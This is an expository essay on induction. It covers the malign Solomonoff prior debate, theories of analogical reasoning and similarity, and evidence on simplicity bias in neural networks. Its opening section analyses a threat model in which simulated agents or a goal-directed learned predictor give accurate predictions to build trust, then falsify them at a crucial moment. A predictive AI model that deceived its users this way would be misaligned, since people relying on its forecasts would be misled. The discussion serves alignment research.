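The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length but not on how long it takes to run. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this could make the prior "malign", as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them and try to influence anyone who uses the prior.

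Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we use the prior to predict what a person will type. One program simulates our universe and reads off what the person types. Its laws of physics may be short, but it also needs instructions for finding that person, which could be long. Another program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have worked out that someone might be using the prior to make important decisions. They simulate our universe, find the decision-makers and arrange for their own universe's output to match what those people observe. Once the decision-makers trust the predictions, the inhabitants change them at a crucial moment to get a result they want.

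The second program can be short, though it sounds far more complicated, because the inhabitants and their plans don't have to be written into it. They arise from running simple laws for a long time. Xu estimates that a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, might need about 16 bytes for its rules, its starting pattern and a way to read off the output. He estimates that a program for a universe with such beings would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, and guesses that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. These are rough guesses, and nobody knows whether intelligent life could evolve from such a small starting pattern.

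If the malign program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about a thousand times the weight, and the data could not distinguish them until their predictions differed. The regret bound would still hold but offer limited protection. If the honest program were 1,000 bits long, the mixture could assign the actual outcome a probability of one in a million on about 50 occasions without exceeding the bound.

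Michael Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether the simulated beings could control the output at all. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen argues that nothing inside their universe reveals which part of it the program reads off. Even if they knew that there were 80 output instructions with three options each, they would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ possibilities. Christiano replies that a program is also very unlikely to read off an ordinary camera on Earth, and that the beings need only do better than the camera. He adds that they could send signals through many of the simplest channels at once. Christiano seems right to compare the beings' chances with the camera's, but neither he nor Cohen can calculate the odds.

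Another objection is that the prior may be correct, because if we really might be in a simulation, our own predictions should take that into account too. Cole Wyeth held this view but partly abandoned it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). People know that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include this assumption, so under it the data could equally come from the inside of a star. A program that models our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision-maker's sensors. A program containing simulators who care only about decision-makers doesn't need those bits, because the simulators already restrict the data in this way.

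Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis that they will interfere also loses weight each time an important moment passes normally.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem has little to do with Solomonoff induction. He imagines an honest AI system that humanity consults about whether to fight a war with aliens. If the system concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its answer will depend on what it expects the simulators to do. On this view, a different prior would help only if it gave less weight to being in a simulation.

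It is also unclear whether the argument applies to predictors that people could build. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that beings inside the mixture could understand it well enough to manipulate it while using less computing power than the mixture itself. One reply there is that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. A limit on running time would exclude programs that simulate entire universes, but a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that it would usually also exclude an accurate simulation of our own universe. The search might then settle on a short program that is itself an efficient learner, and if that learner had goals, it could predict accurately until a false prediction served them.

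## Resemblance and analogy as grounds for inference

Solomonoff induction looks for short programs that fit the data, but people often reason from one case to another without looking for a general rule. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then researchers had seen this only with morphine, which has a similar chemical structure. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, as morphine does, and later tests on animals and people showed that he was right.

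The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of analogical arguments. A source and a target share some known properties, the source has a further property, and so the target plausibly has it too. In Schaumann's argument, the source is morphine, the target is meperidine, and the further property is pain relief.

Bad arguments from analogy can have the same form as good ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. "Is the same colour as" behaves among swans as "is the same length as" does among lines. For example, if two swans each match a third in colour, they match each other, and the same is true of lines and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

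John Stuart Mill thought we could measure the strength of an analogy by counting properties. On his view, if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. But the count depends on how we list the properties. Two red apples agree in one property if we list only "red", but in four if we list "red", "coloured", "not green" and "not blue".

### Likeness, difference and cause

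In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist Keynes (1921) paid as much attention to the differences between cases as to their likenesses. He used "positive analogy" for the properties that a set of cases share and "negative analogy" for those in which they differ. Keynes agreed with Hume that we learn no more from a hundred identical trials than from one. But he thought that Hume, whose example was the taste of eggs, should have varied the trials by eating eggs in town and in the country, in January and in June. If Hume had eaten eggs only in January, their taste might have depended on the season, and a good egg in June would rule that out. For Keynes, extra cases help only because each may differ from the others in a new way, even one that nobody has noticed.

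This is good advice about collecting evidence, but it relies on an assumption. If every property of an egg were independent of all the others, we could infer nothing about the taste of two eggs from any likeness between them. Keynes therefore assumed that the properties of things fall into a finite number of groups whose members occur together. He thought we need only give this assumption some initial probability above zero, because experience can then raise it. But he added, "I do not pretend that I have given any perfectly adequate reason" for the theory. So his learner also starts with a preference, in this case for worlds where properties are connected.

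In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The British philosopher Mary Hesse called such likenesses between the source and target of an analogy horizontal relations. Vertical relations hold within the source or the target, such as any effect the Moon has on the Earth's ability to support life. Hesse required vertical relations to be causal. This rules out the argument about swans, because the logical properties of "is the same colour as" don't cause swans to gather.

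Her condition also rules out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to kill animals. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he proposed an experiment to find out whether it attracted lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

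### What makes an analogy a good one?

Paul Bartha's articulation model, which he defends in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), allows other vertical relations, such as mathematical proof and statistical correlation. It has two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the source has a clear connection between the shared properties and the further property. The second, potential for generalisation, is that we know of no reason why the same connection could not hold in the target.

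For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. We might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. In Bartha's model, we start with a proof of the rectangle result. If the sides are x and y, then x + y equals some constant c, so the area is x(c − x), which calculus shows is largest when x = c/2. The proof uses formulas for perimeter and area and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have matching formulas, x + y + z = c and volume xyz, and a similar method works for functions of two variables. Boxes differ from rectangles in many other ways, but the proof doesn't depend on those. The guess is therefore plausible, by which Bartha means worth investigating, and it is also true.

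In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Lines on Mars looked like canals, but Mars has no canals. Physicists inferred that light waves need a medium, as sound and water waves do, and relativity theory later undermined the idea. Requiring the analogy to rest on a causal relation would not have ruled out this inference, because sound and water waves do depend causally on their media.

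Norton holds that a good analogy depends on a fact about the two things compared. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part. On Earth, sunrise likewise reaches mountain peaks before the plains. The relevant fact is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. If so, it follows by geometry that the bright points are high, and Galileo calculated that the highest was four miles up. Norton remarks that a head turning in a room lit by a lantern would have served as well as the Earth. To judge the strength of such an argument, we should investigate the fact about the rays rather than weigh likenesses against differences.

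Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy, and he thinks Norton is right about Galileo, who had independent evidence about how light behaves. But researchers often don't yet have the fact that would justify the analogy. We can make the guess about boxes before finding the general theorem that covers any number of dimensions. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might emit light at fixed frequencies much as a tuning fork emits sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, because that was what they were trying to find out. It was reasonable to test the idea, even though it failed.

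Bartha seems right about how researchers choose what to test, but a learner that has to predict the next case needs more than a list of answers worth investigating. Norton's facts could supply more, though someone has to infer them from other data. The same is true of Sober's local reasons for preferring simpler hypotheses.

### Carnap's rule and the place of analogy

Rudolf Carnap tried to reduce inductive reasoning to rules for calculating probabilities. Suppose we have made n observations and outcome i has occurred nᵢ times. In his mature system, the probability that it occurs next is

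P(next is i) = (nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + Σαⱼ),

where each α is a positive number that works like a count of imaginary earlier observations, and Σαⱼ is their total. With two outcomes and both α's equal to 1, this is the rule for a coin of unknown bias.

Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that the rule follows from two main assumptions: the order of the observations doesn't matter, and the probability of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of observations. Under the second assumption, likeness between outcomes can't affect their probabilities. Suppose a wheel of fortune has ten numbers and each α is 1. After one spin lands on 7, the probability of another 7 rises from 1/10 to 2/11, and the probability of every other number falls to 1/11. If the wheel might be tilted, we should expect the neighbours 6 and 8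 more than a number on the far side, but the rule gives them all the same probability.

In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), Hesse pointed out a more serious problem. Suppose we record whether metals are silvery, whether they are denser than gold and whether they conduct electricity. There are eight possible descriptions, and we apply Carnap's rule to them with each α equal to 1. We test one sample of platinum, which is silvery and denser than gold, and it conducts. If rhodium were also silvery and denser than gold, it could have only two of the eight descriptions. The description that includes "conducts" would have a count of 1 + 1 and the other 0 + 1, so rhodium would conduct with probability 2/3.

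Rhodium is silvery but less dense than gold. We have never observed either of the two descriptions it could now have, so they have equal counts and the probability is 1/2, the same as before we tested anything. It would still be 1/2 after a hundred samples of platinum.

Hesse showed that, throughout the system Carnap had published by then, one known difference between two similar cases cancels the support that one gives the other. Any two things differ somehow, so we could learn from experience only by ignoring some of the evidence, which Carnap's own principles forbid.

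She also showed that a later system of Carnap's avoids the problem. It averages two methods, one that counts complete descriptions, as above, and one that counts each property separately. Suppose the two methods have equal weight and the α's add up to 2 in each count. After one sample of platinum, the probability that another metal conducts is 75% if it agrees with platinum in both of the other properties, 60% if it agrees in one and 57% if it agrees in neither. The sample now gives more support when the metals share more properties, and still gives some when they share neither. Huttegger, discussing a later version by Patrick Maher, finds it hard to see why the possibility that properties are independent should have anything to do with likeness.

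His own repair puts the likeness between kinds into the rule directly. For two kinds of thing, the probability that the next thing of kind 1 has outcome i is

(nᵢ₁ + βnᵢ₂ + αᵢ₁) / (N₁ + βN₂ + Σαⱼ₁).

Here nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₂ count how often outcome i has occurred in each kind, and N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of observations. The new number, β, sets how much an observation of kind 2 counts towards predictions about kind 1. Suppose a metal can be a good conductor, a poor conductor or an insulator, and each α is 1. We have tested eight samples of platinum, all good conductors, and no rhodium. If β is 0, rhodium has a probability of 1/3 of being a good conductor. If β is 1/2, the probability is (4 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 71%. If β is 1, so that a platinum sample counts as much as a rhodium sample, the probability is 82%.

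Huttegger derives this formula from explicit assumptions, so its users can check what they are assuming. Under the formula, the influence of the other kind never fades. Suppose a drug works for 90% of women and 30% of men, a trial includes equal numbers of each, and β is 1/2. As the trial grows, the predicted chance that the drug works for the next man approaches (0.3 + 0.45)/1.5, or 50%, rather than 30%. Huttegger defends this for cases where results in the two groups stay linked, and notes that in other analogical rules the influence fades as data accumulate. If the two success rates are separate and stable, a rule in which the influence fades is clearly better.

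The formula also gives no way to choose β. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, objects that similarity parameters in systems like Carnap's depend on a measure of distance between properties, which we rarely have. Even colours, for which such a measure seems natural, can be arranged in a space in many ways.

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman, who invented "grue", called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things are alike in some respect, so we learn little from calling them similar until we know which respects count. At an airport check-in, an onlooker may group the luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its destination.

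In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that makes this complaint precise. Suppose we have N objects that we can tell apart, and we count two predicates as the same if they pick out the same set of objects. There are then 2ᴺ predicates, because each object can be in the set or out of it. Every pair of objects shares the same number of these predicates, 2ᴺ⁻², because the set must contain both objects and can contain any combination of the other N − 2.

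The ugly duckling theorem is so named because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. With two swans and one duckling, any pair shares two predicates. The swans share "is a swan" and "is a bird". The duckling and the first swan share "is a bird" and "is not the second swan".

On the numbers 0 to 18, the inputs 0 and 4 share 2¹⁷ (131,072) predicates, as does every other pair. A learner that copies the answer of the known input most similar to 0 therefore has no reason to choose 4 over 11. Most of these predicates are arbitrary groupings such as "is 0, 4, 7 or 15", and it is natural to give them less weight. The theorem shows that one input can be more similar to 0 than another only if the predicates have unequal weights, just as the data can favour one answer over another only if the learner has an unequal prior.

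### Generalising from one example

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. Under this law, if a person or animal has learned a response to one stimulus, the chance that they respond in the same way to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two in a "psychological space". Shepard built these spaces from data on people and pigeons, placing stimuli such as colours, shapes and speech sounds closer together the more readily subjects generalised between them.

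He also explained why the curve should have this shape. Suppose a bird eats a berry of a certain size and finds it good. It can assume that good berries occupy some range of sizes that includes this one, but it doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. If the range has width s and is equally likely to lie anywhere that covers the first berry, the chance that it also covers a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. We then average over the possible widths. If their probability density is μ²se^(−μs), which has an average width of 2/μ, the result is

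g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) μ²s e^(−μs) ds = e^(−μd),

where the integral runs from d to infinity. With an average width of 10 units, the bird should expect a berry 5 units away to be good with a probability of 37%, and one 10 units away with a probability of 14%. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about the widths give nearly the same curve.

This doesn't answer Goodman, because the law describes how generalisation declines with distance, but the distances come from the subjects' behaviour. It does suggest that we might judge similarity in order to estimate whether two things belong to the same useful category.

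Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the idea in 2001 from ranges to any collection of candidate categories. In the simplest case, if we learn that x belongs to an unknown category, the probability that y does too is

(total prior of the categories containing both x and y) / (total prior of the categories containing x).

If we know that 9 belongs to a category, and every set of the numbers 0 to 18 is equally likely to be that category, the probability that another number y also belongs is 2¹⁷/2¹⁸, or 1/2, for every y. The example therefore teaches us nothing about other numbers. If instead the category must be an unbroken range, and all ranges are equally likely, the probability depends on y. Of the 100 ranges that contain 9, 90 also contain 10, 50 contain 14 and 10 contain 18, so the probabilities for those numbers are 90%, 50% and 10%. Similarity is then a weighted count of shared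 predicates, as in Watanabe's theorem, with the weights set by the prior.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths also considered examples drawn at random from the category. Each example then has a probability of 1/m under a category with m members, so an example that fits supports a small category more than a large one. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the first example is 16. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers, so the example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 8. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the factor is about 4,800. In Tenenbaum's experiments, people who had seen only 16 thought many different numbers might belong to the category, while those who had seen all four examples accepted the other powers of two and rejected almost everything else.

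The same calculation can therefore look like judging by resemblance when it averages the predictions of many categories that are still possible, and like following a rule when one category has nearly all the probability.

### How a similarity measure acts as a prior

Some learning algorithms take a similarity measure as an input. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs, subject to some mathematical conditions. We can show that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a prior over functions. Suppose the learner considers functions of the form

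f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …,

where each φ is a fixed feature of the input and each weight w is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Before seeing any data, the learner expects every f(x) to be 0 on average. The average of f(x)f(x′) is

φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …,

because the average of wᵢwⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. This sum is the kernel k(x, x′). It is also the covariance of the two answers, which measures how strongly they vary together. So if two inputs are similar according to the kernel, the prior expects their answers to be related.

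After one observation, that input x₁ has the answer y₁, the learner's best prediction for a new input x is

y₁ × k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁).

With one observation, the prediction is the known answer scaled by the new input's similarity to the known input. With more observations, it is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all the known inputs, with weights that make the predictions fit every known answer.

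Two learners can both judge by resemblance and still predict differently, because their kernels imply different priors. Suppose both observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and treat the answers as ordinary numbers. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ comes from a single feature, the input itself, so its prior contains only straight lines through zero, and it predicts 0 for input 0. The kernel e^(−|x − x′|/10) has the same shape as Shepard's curve, and its prior contains irregular functions whose values are closely related only over short distances. For an input below all the known ones, its prediction depends only on the nearest known input, so for input 0 it predicts 4e^(−0.4), or about 2.7. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises the prediction to 3.98, close to the 4 that copying the nearest neighbour would give.

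### When resemblance and simplicity agree

In kernel methods, the bias towards resemblance is the same as a bias towards one kind of simplicity, small weights. Independent standard normal priors on the weights give a set of weights a density proportional to e^(−(w₁² + w₂² + …)/2), so functions with small weights are more probable. When the observations contain no noise, the kernel's prediction is exactly that of the function that fits them with the smallest sum of squared weights.

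In the earlier example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ was trained on one case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2, and the smallest weights gave a prediction of 1 for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The kernel for this model is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. The new case has a similarity of 1 to the training case, which has a similarity of 2 to itself, so the kernel prediction is half the known answer, which is also 1. With x₁ in millimetres, the similarities become 100 and 101, and both methods predict 1.98.

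The agreement can fail for other measures of simplicity. Suppose we record whether berries are red, shiny, round, small and smooth. We know four edible berries, which are all red, and each lacks only one of the other four features, a different one for each berry. We also know four poisonous berries, none of which is red, and each has only one of the other four features, again a different one for each berry. A new berry is red but not shiny, round, small or smooth.

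The rule "edible if red" fits all eight berries. Only ten rules use a single feature, so specifying this one takes 3.3 bits, compared with 8 bits to list the eight labels. A learner that prefers short rules in this language predicts that the new berry is edible. The new berry differs from each poisonous berry in two of the five features and from each edible one in three, so a learner that judges by resemblance and counts all features equally predicts that it is poisonous. Researchers use similar designs to find out which bias a neural network has.

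The result depends on the language and on the weights. The rule "edible if it has at least three of the five features" also fits all eight berries and, like the resemblance learner, classes the new one as poisonous. In a language with a short word for this rule, it could be the simplest hypothesis. If colour counts for more than twice as much as each other feature, the new berry is closer to the edible ones, so the resemblance learner classes it as edible. The eight berries give the learner some reason to raise the weight of colour, since colour is the only feature that separates the two groups perfectly, but a learner that changes its weights for this reason is already looking for a simple rule.

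## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and is that why they generalise?

A neural network computes its answer in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. ReLU, a popular activation function, returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Many networks have far more weights than training examples. They often predict new cases well, even though the classical view implies that they should overfit.

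### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) drew attention to this puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A network with about 1.6 million weights labelled every training image correctly and got 86% of the test images right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It matched every random label but scored 10% on the test images, the same as guessing. Another network matched 95% of the random labels on a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

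A model class with low capacity can't do this, because every function in it has similar error rates on training data and on new data. A network from such a class that failed on new images would also fail on many of the training images. Here the training error was 0 and the test error was 90%, so the guarantees from uniform convergence can't explain why the same network did well with the true labels.

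Engineers often add techniques meant to limit overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. These don't explain the result either. With weight decay and randomly cropped training images, the network scored 89% on the test images, and without them it still scored 86%.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still matched every training label, including the wrong ones, but their test error rose gradually toward the level of guessing as more labels were randomised. Fitting the training data perfectly and still predicting well is known as benign interpolation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes how this can happen when the learned function is a simple function plus narrow spikes. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "ship", the function can return "ship" for that photograph and others almost identical to it, and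 "cat" for all other cats. New photographs rarely land on a spike, so the wrong label causes few errors.

Larger networks can even do better. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured test error for several learning methods as they enlarged the model class. The error fell and then rose, as the classical theory predicts, until the class was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Some researchers have since argued that for several of these methods the second fall disappears under a better measure of capacity, but they did not examine deep networks. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

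### What gradient descent does with spare weights

When many settings of the weights fit the data, the training method determines which one we get. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). If we use gradient descent to reduce half the squared error, each step adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and they approach (1, 2). They can't reach (5, 0), because every step keeps the second weight at twice the first. For the input (1, 0), the trained model predicts 1, while the weights (5, 0) would give 5.

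The weights (1, 2) have the smallest norm of any that fit. The training error has no penalty for large weights, so researchers call gradient descent's tendency to find them an implicit bias. This bias comes from the starting point and the direction of the steps. If we start from (4, 0) instead, gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4), and the prediction for (1, 0) is 4.2.

The bias, like the norm, depends on the units of the inputs. If we halve the second feature, the training input becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero then ends at (2.5, 2.5) and predicts 2.5 for the new input.

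The same example suggests why a larger class might do better. If the model has only the first feature, the only weight that fits is 5. With both features, the smallest weights that fit have a norm of 2.24, and a third feature with the value 2 would reduce the norm to 1.67. Belkin explains the second fall in test error similarly, since a larger class can contain a smoother function that fits all the data. But this helps only if smoother functions are better for the problem.

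For linear models like this one, the preference for small norms has been proved mathematically. A deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the proof doesn't apply directly, and researchers have had to look for a simplicity bias by experiment.

### Counting the functions of random networks

An untrained network with random weights can be more likely to compute some functions than others, because many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might answer yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and no otherwise. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a bell curve centred on 0, about 55% of draws give a unit that always answers yes or always answers no, even though only 2 of the 16 possible functions do that.

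Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did a similar count for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r). By this rule, the most common function appears about once in 89 samples, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because the rarest functions are too rare to appear in any practical sample.

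To measure simplicity, they wrote out each function's 128 answers in a fixed order and calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting string, which is low if the string keeps repeating earlier stretches of itself. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general result about mappings from inputs to outputs, which gives the upper limit

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of getting the function f from random weights, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

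Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often its answer changes when one input changes. The measures agree on average but not for every function. For example, "yes if an odd number of inputs are on" is a short rule, but changing any one input changes its answer, so it is as complex as possible by the last measure.

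This experiment shows that random networks favour simple functions, but some other property of networks might explain why they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by varying the strength of the bias. They used the same seven inputs but replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. With tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested them on the other 64.

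About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data, and choosing one at random does no better than chance on unseen data. The networks with a strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors than those with a weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But complex functions are so numerous that a random network was still more likely to compute a complex one. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a 100-bit function as a 20-bit one. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the 100-bit functions are together 256 times as likely as the 20-bit ones. In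 the strongly biased networks, the two effects nearly cancelled.

The bias also seems to persist after training. Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random networks with a calculation of how well functions of each complexity could fit the data. This predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, with good accuracy for several targets and training set sizes. This is fairly strong evidence that, in these small networks, gradient descent mostly finds functions that were already likely with random weights.

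They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Wider initial weights again led to worse generalisation. Wider weights also made the random networks more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between different answers are packed. The strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage when half the labels were random. The evidence is less direct because these networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why networks generalise at all, and they think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that arise during training.

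### When a weaker preference works better

If the bias exists before training, it must come from how the network is built. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traced it largely to the activation function. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that *Neural Redshift* measured simplicity by Fourier analysis, which breaks a network's function into waves. A function made mostly of long, slow waves counts as simple. *Neural Redshift* also found that changing the weights in layers that rescale a network's internal signals could strengthen or weaken the bias.

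In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a learning procedure to design new activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and a close relative of it. On several other tasks, the new activation functions performed better than ReLU by making complex functions more likely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* gives learning from tables of data as an example of such a task. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to suit image classification well, but it does not suit every task.

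Teney and colleagues measured simplicity by following a network's output along a straight path from one example to another and adding up the sizes of the changes. Outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1 along the path give a total of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3. Chang and colleagues object that this measure confuses complexity with size, because multiplying every output by ten makes the total ten times as large even when the outputs follow a straight line. They instead compare how strongly a network responds to slow and to fast variations across an image. They tested both measures on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after replacing its activation function with progressively smoother ones. As the activation function in one version became smoother, the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while the ratio of the response to slow variations to the response to fast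 ones rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

They also found that the best strength of bias differs even among image tasks. Networks with a weaker simplicity bias were harder to fool with deliberately altered images, and those with a stronger one did better on images from unfamiliar sources.

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a polynomial to the output along each path. Their measure, the effective degree, adds up the degrees of the polynomial's terms, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 in 27 different ways. Networks with a lower effective degree tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and the effective degree correlated with this gap more strongly than the other measures they compared did. Networks with a larger weight norm also tended to have smaller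 gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks generalise because their weights are small.

Adding a penalty for high effective degree during training also improved generalisation on images, on text and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the property and observed the effect. However, they chose this way of weighting the coefficients partly because it worked best in their tests. Their results therefore show that controlling effective degree is useful, but not that simplicity in general is responsible for the improvement.

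### Does a short description guarantee success?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theory already explains these results. He recommends combining a very flexible model class with a "soft" bias, which favours simple functions without excluding complex ones. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ > 1, so the penalty is heavier for higher powers. On three problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial. A penalised degree-150 polynomial described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise, so benign interpolation isn't unique to neural networks.

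For neural networks, Wilson appeals to a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. He supports this with a bound on the error rate of a single function h. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R(h) is the error rate on new data, R̂(h) is the error rate on n training examples, and K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, given the design of the network. Any compressed file that stores the network gives an upper limit on K(h), apart from a small correction. We can therefore train a network, compress it, and put the size of the file into the formula.

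Suppose a network fits 50,000 training images perfectly and we can compress it to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ at 5%, its error rate on new images is at most about 24%. If we instead store 1.6 million uncompressed weights at 32 bits each, the bound is about 1,880%, which is useless.

The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones, which capacity can't do. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and can almost never be described in fewer. A network that reproduces them all can't be compressed much below that size, so the bound is above 100%. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters, including language models.

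Bounds like this are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine PAC learning theory with a prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues used one based on P(U), the probability that a network with random weights would match all m training labels:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here ε is the expected error rate on new data, if training picks each function that fits about as often as random weights would. With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and no preference among labellings, P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on ε is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The actual networks did better than this on simpler data. Valle Pérez and colleagues divided each collection of images into two groups of five classes and trained two kinds of network on 10,000 images:

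| Images | Network | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Clothing (fashion-MNIST) | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Clothing (fashion-MNIST) | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

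The bounds rise and fall with the actual errors, but they are loose, and for photographs they are close to useless.

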